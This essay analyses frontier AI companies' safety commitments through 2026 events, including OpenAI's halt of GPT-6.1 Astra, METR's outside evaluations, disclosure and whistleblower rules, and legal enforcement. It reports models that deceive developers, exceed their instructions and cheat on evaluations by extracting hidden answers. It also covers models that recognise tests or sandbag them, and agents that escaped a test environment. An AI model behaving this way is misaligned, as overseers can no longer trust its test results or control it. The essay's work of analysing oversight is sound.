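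Much of this disagreement is about whether tests will give enough warning. If they will, a company can keep building until it reaches a threshold and then stop. If a dangerous model can look harmless in tests, or do serious damage while they are still running, an if-then commitment may take effect too late. The Hugging Face hack is some evidence for this concern, but OpenAI's caution over Astra in August supports the view that tests will give enough warning, since the company acted on preliminary evidence before releasing the model.

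Short stops are feasible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These examples don't show whether a company could stop for two years.

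A credible promise need not require a general halt, but it needs to specify a circumstance in which the company will stop, and the stop should last until the problem is solved. A company that promises only to do its best with safeguards has left out the part of the if-then commitment that is hardest to keep. Whether a conditional stop is also adequate depends on how likely the tests are to miss a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at one in ten has good reason to side with Soares, even if every company keeps its word.

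### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had released earlier that month. It had planned to launch the new version in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in finishing tasks but did poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

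Beaumont calls this a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls it a cancellation. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped the planned release but said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

The halt came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. It shows that a leading developer can act on bad test results shortly before a launch, even when the timing is awkward. Jackson thinks the company deserves a fair bit of credit, and that seems right.

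It is much less clear that OpenAI was keeping a promise. Its framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, and has no separate threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. The framework may be indirectly relevant, because OpenAI listed alignment and monitoring among the safeguards for Astra. But Jain referred only to "the bar", and if OpenAI had decided that the model cleared it, outsiders would have had no definite rule to hold the company to.

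Outsiders also don't know how high that bar is. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the version already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute's Robert Kirk said it had also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI's bar apparently lies between these two versions.

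It is also hard to say how much the halt cost OpenAI. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but also that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so a risky launch might have cost more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its own delay two months later. One day's trading is weak evidence, but if investors do reward caution, companies will find it easier to keep a promise to stop, and each stop will reveal less about whether they would still stop if it meant a real loss.

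Jackson mainly objects that no private company should make this decision, because even if OpenAI continues to behave sensibly, a rival might use the delay to get ahead. OpenAI also controls when it starts again. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the halt, and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The statement doesn't specify the safeguards or how anyone else could tell that they were ready.

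## Testing and auditing by outsiders

OpenAI could have asked an outsider to confirm that its new safeguards were ready. But people use "independent review" for three different jobs. An evaluator tests the model, an auditor checks whether the company has followed its own rules, and a risk reviewer judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.

METR mostly tests models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with OpenAI, Anthropic or both on twelve of them. The other three, all on Chinese models, involved no company.

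The word "audit" causes much of the confusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for checking a company's claims and for evaluating its models and practices, so one auditor might do all three. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind. But in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had said it didn't mean to claim that it had audited anything.

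### Following the rules and still being unsafe

Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a model if fewer than 1% of attempts to get instructions for making a pathogen succeed. Testers find that 0.5% succeed, and the company releases the model after the required executive signs off. An auditor would find that the company had followed its policy. But if each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 wordings has about a 92% chance of getting the instructions at least once. A risk reviewer should reject the release, and probably the policy too.

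Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in 2026. Its February risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026), which had also seen unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a report would have missed this. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so its conclusion doesn't mean that the risk was high. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, was more favorable. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although the reviewers wanted more analysis in places.

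A risk reviewer also needs a standard of acceptable risk. Technical expertise can help estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

### What outsiders need

Evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards. A model that refuses questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if it could otherwise answer them, and that ability matters if the safeguards fail.

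Outsiders also need information from inside the company, because no test of a model will reveal that managers ignored an incident report. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors see incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs, and interview staff. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), deeper access let the group state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Outside access can now go deep enough that METR has also red-teamed the systems OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents internally.

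Evaluators need enough time before the release decision because good tests are slow to design and interpret, and a company that has already announced a launch will find it hard to act on bad results. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor typically spends a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company says and catches only glaring problems. At the next, the auditor spends months and relies mainly on direct evidence, which is enough to confirm that the company followed its release rule for a particular model. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment, but they aren't feasible yet.

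Outside testers' freedom to publish matters even when their results are good, because readers have less reason to believe favorable results if the company could have blocked unfavorable ones.

An evaluator's pay should not depend on the result, but even an evaluator paid a fixed fee may favor the company in the hope of being hired again. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are only about four leading frontier developers. The auditor could also take clients that are not frontier developers, or someone other than the companies could pay it.

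Evaluators need protection from retaliation. A company that dislikes a report could cut off the evaluator's access to its models or threaten to sue over a breach of its terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which protect people who test or audit in good faith, provided they follow established practices. A company could also guarantee an evaluator access for several years, so that one critical report wouldn't end it.

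### What the leading developers allow

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access any customer had. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and system cards sometimes omitted their names. Companies often updated a model after a test without letting outsiders test it again.

METR had much better access in 2026, but the terms of that access varied between projects. The table compares METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June.

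| | Risk report on four companies | Test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | The final model and a version without safeguards, with raw reasoning |
| Other information | How each company used and monitored AI internally | Answers to a questionnaire, and some internal incidents |
| Control over publication | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw without METR saying so | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
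| Payment to METR | None | None |

OpenAI's power of approval gave it the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions after the review. Still, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had won greater freedom for its report on the four companies, published only a month earlier, but that freedom did not carry over to this evaluation.

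The report on the four companies was weak in a different way, because METR's terms let a company that expected a bad result withdraw without the public ever knowing. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. METR offered the option to withdraw partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR is funded by donations, so fear of losing a fee cannot explain this caution, but an evaluator that needs access has a reason to be polite even if nobody threatens it.

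In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access and the right to publish without editorial control, apart from limited redactions. This would go further than either arrangement in the table. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations also wants companies to disclose how they fund evaluators and on what terms. He suggests that companies give the money to an independent non-profit, which would fund the evaluators. He notes that companies have also hired staff away from evaluators with offers of cash and equity, which gives an evaluator's staff a reason not to offend a possible future employer.

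### Whether a company can assess itself

The argument that self-assessment can't be credible runs roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence about how safe a model is.
2. The company can see it, but has a lot to gain from a favourable verdict.
3. Outsiders cannot tell an honest favourable verdict from a biased one.
4. A favourable verdict therefore gives them little reason to rely on the model beyond whatever trust they already had in the company.

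Companies could give outsiders more evidence by publishing more. But some details have to stay confidential, such as exactly how someone might use a model to make a weapon, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

Having a lot to lose from an accident does not always keep a company's safety verdicts honest. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid crashes, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX disasters as a case where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety.

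The argument for outside testing is weaker when a developer's verdict on its own model is unfavourable. OpenAI had little reason to invent its finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so outsiders could reasonably believe it. They have much less reason to believe a company that says its model is safe enough to release, and most releases depend on that kind of verdict.

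Defenders of self-assessment can accept all of this and still argue that outsiders would do no better, partly because there aren't enough experts. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement from inside METR that it and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build tests fast enough. Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. But many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under supervision.

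Elon Musk has suggested that the big developers test one another's models, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried this. A rival has the expertise and a motive to look hard for faults, but it may exaggerate them, or go easy on a company that will soon be testing the rival's models in return.

Another reply is that outsiders are a security risk. That is a good reason not to give them copies of the weights, but evaluators often don't need copies. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on its own systems and gave METR remote access, even to the version without safeguards. Auditors can read sensitive documents at the company's offices and on its computers, much as advisers in a merger inspect the other firm's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest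 levels, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they use codenames. Leaks are still possible, but a company that trusts thousands of employees with its secrets can probably trust a few auditors under similar rules.

The objection that the methods are immature is harder to answer. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, if it excluded those attempts. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust,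 but it still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on test scores OpenAI provided.

So even a well-qualified outsider had to rely on the company's own evidence. But METR published all three figures and explained why it distrusted them, whereas a company in a hurry to launch could have published only the 11-hour figure. Poor methods are a problem whether the company or an outsider uses them, and they are a good reason not to let either issue a simple certificate of safety, which the public may read as a guarantee.

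### Models that recognise tests

Tests are less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar behaviour, in which a model thinks about how a grader will score it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

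Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models while passing every safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that 80% of the dangerous models detect the test and behave safely until it ends. The test then catches only 18% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 10% chance before testing. A company that promised to release only models that pass could keep its promise while giving the public almost no protection.

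A test can underestimate a model's ability if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can try to counter this by training a copy of the model to do the task, but at the end of 2025 few companies gave outsiders the access they needed to do so. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep or train on an evaluator's questions without permission, to stop models from memorising them.

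A promise that depends on test results should specify what the company will do when the tests stop being informative. Failing any model that often mentions being tested would encourage the company to train the model not to mention it, and the model might go on recognising tests silently. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so would pressure the model to hide its intentions. A company could promise to avoid such training and let an auditor check its training records.

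Evidence from ordinary use inside the company can also help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since those models may have learned to evade monitoring. To find out, outsiders would need regular, deep access to the company's internal systems, not just a chance to test a model shortly before release.

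### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

A permanent body with its own staff could handle outside testing and auditing better than a series of temporary arrangements. Demis Hassabis proposed such a body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people in the industry and resolves disputes. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

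Under Hassabis's plan, the AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. It would test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. At first it would design the tests with the companies, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret. Companies would begin by sharing models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

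Like the brokerage industry that FINRA oversees, frontier AI changes too quickly for most legislatures to keep up with, has secrets that a supervisor must see, and can afford to pay for the supervision. But FINRA has thousands of members, while a body for frontier AI would depend on a handful, and losing one could ruin its budget. FINRA can also check a broker's records against settled rules on fraud and record-keeping, whereas nobody has rules that precise for deciding whether a model is safe.

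The plan also has gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch. Even the full 30 days would allow only the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance. Because the tests are tied to release, they would not have covered the Hugging Face hack.

Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the essay was published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Altman and Amodei then published their own proposals. All three men wanted independent testing before release but disagreed about how much power Washington should have, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just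 agreed on one thing*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed creating their own standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information). They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027, and it does not appear to have started work by early December.

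Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Concern about White House control is reasonable, given how the Defense Department treated Anthropic. But FINRA's authority comes largely from the law and the SEC behind it, and the companies' version of FINRA would have neither.

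The planned authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. These would be useful, particularly as the White House accord has its own clause on auditors. But the companies had not settled what the authority could do to a member that failed a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that companies must be required to fix the problems testers find. Unless the authority can impose that requirement, a company could fail its tests and release the model anyway.

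## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A company that fails a test and releases its model anyway faces consequences only if somebody finds out. Disclosure makes discovery more likely, even though the company writes it, because making a specific false statement is risky. A claim to monitor AI agents "closely" is hard to disprove. But if a company says it monitors 95% of their sessions when it monitors only 60%, one employee with access to the logs can show that the figure is false.

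Companies can still mislead people by leaving things out. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. So someone outside the company has to see more than the company chooses to publish.

### Four audiences

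Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The public should learn that a safeguard failed, for how long, and whether the company knows of anyone who exploited it, but not how the jailbreak works. An external evaluator needs the exact wording to check the company's fix. Other developers also need it quickly, because it may work on their models. The company should tell a government body about any user who tried to make the pathogen, since that body can investigate the person and the company can't.

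Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a more general division of information by who receives it. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models, how people use them and what it plans to train next. Information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a method of aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

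This scheme does not include the public among its recipients. A company that has made a promise to the public owes the public enough information to judge whether it kept that promise, even if leaving the public out may suit a system for helping officials and experts manage risks. Governments would also have to meet demanding requirements. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to be impartial and able to protect, understand and act on secret information. After the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic, a company might reasonably doubt that the government would be impartial.

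### What to share before training

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, builds on two of the Seoul commitments, paragraph I on assessing risks and paragraph VII on public reporting. He lists eight things a company could share before training starts:

| Item | Why outsiders would want it | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Evaluators and government agencies can plan their work | Left open |
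| Expected amount of computation | It shows whether the run crosses a regulatory threshold | Left open |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may give a model dangerous abilities | Left open |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Governments can prepare | Left open |
| Plans for monitoring risks during training | Training can produce surprises | The public, without details that would expose weaknesses |
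| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Governments know where frontier training is happening | The home government alone, where publication would increase risk |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Governments can help protect the model | The public learns whether security is sufficient, and the home government gets the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Outsiders can later compare the plan with what happened | The public |

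Where the table says "left open", Belfield describes the benefits and drawbacks of publication and says somebody must weigh them. That is reasonable in a short paper meant to start a discussion, but until somebody else weighs them, the company decides, as it does under the Seoul text. As a compromise, the company could give dates, computation and data to its home government and the evaluators, and publish whether it expects the model to cross one of its thresholds. Rivals would learn something from this, but the public would also learn that an if-then commitment was about to apply.

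Belfield points out that outsiders can check the items against one another. Suppose a company reports a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company also reports that the run will use only 10²⁶ operations, either the chips will stand idle two-thirds of the time or one of the figures is wrong. Capabilities are harder to check because the amount of computation predicts them only roughly.

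### Seven kinds of report

Belfield's list covers the period before training ends. Outsiders also need to know about test results, internal use, incidents and failures to follow the safety framework. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how detailed AI regulation should be, argues that reporting requirements can be quite specific because what governments need to know is relatively clear. The entries below are invented.

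| Subject | Uninformative entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | "We are working on our next generation of models." | "Training starts on 1 March and will take about 90 days. We expect the model to cross our cyber threshold but not our biological one." |
| Evaluations | "The model stayed below our level of concern." | "With its refusals switched off, the model answered 26 of 48 questions correctly. We had set the limit at 60% before the test." |
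| Safeguards | "Robust safeguards block harmful requests." | "In 400 hours, testers got full answers to 3 of 50 forbidden questions. We have blocked two of the three methods they used." |
| Internal deployment | "Staff use the model under strict oversight." | "Since 2 June, 300 engineers have used the model to write code. It has internet access. We monitor 92% of its sessions." |
| Security | "We take security extremely seriously." | "An outside firm tried four ways of copying the weights and succeeded with one. We closed that gap on 9 July, and the firm has confirmed it." |
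| Incidents | "We identified and resolved an issue during testing." | "On 4 August an agent left its test environment and read another company's files for six hours. That company alerted us." |
| Departures from the framework | "We continue to refine our approach." | "We released the model without the second weapons test that section 4 requires. The chief executive approved this. We will finish the test by 15 September." |

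A report on training plans should also state what would make the company stop training early. The company should file the report before the run and correct it if tests during training contradict its forecast of the model's capabilities. Even wrong forecasts are useful, because if a company's models repeatedly turn out more capable than it expected, its safety margins are probably too small.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria for reporting evaluations. A good report identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It includes a sample question, compares the model with people and shows how much the results vary. It also gives the score that would count as reassuring or alarming, and states whether the company chose it before or after seeing the result. In one of the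 paper's examples, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60%, the level science undergraduates achieve, would be strong evidence that a model lacks an expert's ability to solve laboratory problems.

The number of questions matters too. A model that answers 26 of 48 correctly scores 54%, which is under the 60% limit. But with so few questions, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%. If it scored the same percentage on 480 questions, the range would be about 50% to 59%, and the company could be fairly confident that the model was below the limit.

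McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. It could also leave out tests that went badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposal for reporting evaluations, therefore asks whether developers ran tests on earlier versions of a model and didn't report them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one version of a test. If the company tries five versions and reports only the best result, it has an 83% chance of being able to report a pass. Evaluators should have all the results in time to influence the release decision, and the public should have the report on the day of release.

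A report on safeguards should explain who attacked them, for how long and how successfully, and which weaknesses remain. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report when their procedures failed or they did not adopt them. A developer can withhold an attack method from the public until it has a fix, but has no good reason to withhold it from the evaluator.

Reports on internal deployment should cover what each model is allowed to do, how many people and agents use it, and how much of that use the company monitors. The company should update them whenever it gives a model important new permissions, which may be months before release. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 shows why general assurances are not enough. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state had been investigating the company since the Hugging Face attack.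 The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran tests of this kind under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. These allegations have not been proven in court. But if OpenAI had published how many test sessions it monitored and how fast it responded to alerts, outsiders could have judged its oversight before the attack.

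Belfield proposes that companies publish only enough about their security to confirm that they meet their commitments. They would give the details to their home government, including where they stand on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. The published information has little value unless the company names the standard it claims to meet and an outsider confirms the claim.

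Kolt and colleagues say incident reports should include near misses. The AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports by 2024, covered only harm from systems already in use, so it would have left out an agent that escaped during a test and did no damage. A report should describe what the model did, what caused it, how long it lasted, whom it affected and what the company has changed. It should also identify who noticed the incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That suggests a weakness in monitoring that would not be clear from a description of the hack alone. A company could alert the victims and a government body within a day, even with incomplete facts, and publish a fuller account within weeks.

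Incident totals are hard to interpret without a definition of what was counted. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Both numbers could be right, because Mills's figure covers two companies and many kinds of problematic step. Neither figure is a count of incidents that harmed people outside the companies.

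When a company departs from its safety framework, it should name the rule it didn't follow, the model involved, the person who approved the decision, the reason and any precautions it took instead. It should report a planned departure in advance and an accidental one within days of discovering it. Few companies will volunteer that they have broken a promise, so an executive should also regularly sign a statement that there were no other departures. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a company that reports nothing followed its rules or failed to record a breach.

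### Attackers, trade secrets and the incentive not to look

Some details would help an attacker, and companies are right to withhold them from the public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. One of their sample questions omits the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see that it asks for a detailed protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

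To protect trade secrets, a company can file the full report confidentially with a government body and publish a shorter version. But it should not be the only judge of what counts as secret. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. If so, the redactions kept information from the officials investigating the incidents, not just from competitors. Sharing secrets directly with competitors can raise antitrust problems, so Belfield suggests sharing them through a third party or a government.

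Belfield responds to objections about paperwork by saying that companies already have the information on his list. This argument is weaker for incidents, because a company may not know about an incident unless it looks, and a duty to report gives it a reason not to look. Suppose two companies each have 100 serious incidents a year. One monitors its agents well, finds 80 and reports them all. The other hardly monitors, and finds and reports five. The careful company appears to have sixteen times as many incidents. California's complaint may make companies even warier, because it uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control against the company.

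Protected reporting can reduce the incentive to hide incidents. A regulator agrees not to punish a company on the basis of a prompt and honest report, much as aviation authorities often do for pilots who report their own mistakes. The protection needs limits, or a company could excuse any breach by reporting it. It could cover near misses and honest errors, but not deliberate breaches or harm to outsiders. Companies should also have to report how much they monitor, so that readers can tell whether a low incident count reflects few incidents or little monitoring.

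### Employees and whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a skipped test or an ignored warning that never appears in a report. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. How much it helps depends on whom it covers, what they may report and to whom, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. A contractor who runs safety tests may see as much as a permanent employee, but a narrow law might protect only the employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

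A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would miss much of what worries safety staff, because breaking a voluntary commitment is often legal. A company could fill this gap by promising that its confidentiality agreements don't apply when staff report a suspected breach of its safety framework to a named outside body.

In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. OpenAI pointed in response to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked the company who its whistleblower channels report to. The answer matters because a hotline is of little use for complaints about a launch if it leads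 to the managers responsible for it.

Some employees go to politicians or the press instead. The speaker of New York's city council urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Jacob Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Public testimony can attract attention that an internal complaint would not. But someone who has left a company can't see what it does next, and a general warning about AI's dangers doesn't show whether the company broke a particular promise.

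### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

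OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on 9 October, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

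The three researchers gave their account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. Balesni, who worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a news site.

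Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two are partly compatible, since Korbak could have broken a rule on confidential information while doing his job of talking to METR. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets and may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details about former employees. But it is asking the public to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence, in a case involving the people who helped outsiders investigate the company.

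The dismissals could make disclosure harder even if they were justified. The researchers wrote that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, and feared that the company might use them as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors less access. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safer to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may tell the investigators. It could also let someone independent of management review any dismissal of an employee who has worked with the investigators. The reviewer could read the confidential evidence and publish only whether it supports the company's decision.

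## What legal force a promise can have

A promise about release, like a written agreement about what staff may tell investigators, is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y. It then trains a model that crosses X, finds that Y needs three more months of work, and releases the model anyway because an early launch is worth $200 million. The consequences it risks depend mostly on where it made the promise.

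| Where the promise appears | Who can act on a breach | What they must prove | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement, under US consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | The statement was likely to mislead customers about something they cared about | Often only an order at first, with penalties for breaking the order |
| A statement to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | The statement was false or misleading and important to investors, and usually that the company knew or was reckless | Damages and penalties |
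| A contract | The other party | The company broke the contract, and usually that this caused a loss | Damages, or a court order to stop |
| A corporate charter | Shareholders | The directors ignored the charter | Usually a court order |
| A safety framework, under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company did not comply with its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
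| A safety framework, under New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state's attorney general | The same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| A safety framework, under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company broke the Act intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and access to the EU market |

### A public statement

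If the promise appears only on the company's website, members of the public generally can't sue for breach of contract, because they gave the company nothing in return. In the United States, however, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. It allows the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

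The sample promise would be hard to enforce under this law. A statement about the future doesn't become false because the company later changes its mind, so the FTC would probably have to show that the company never meant to wait for Y, or that it kept the promise on its website after releasing the model without Y. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone choosing a model to write software may not care whether it has a safeguard against helping with pathogens. The FTC would have a much easier case if the company had written "every model we sell above X has Y", which is a claim about the present.

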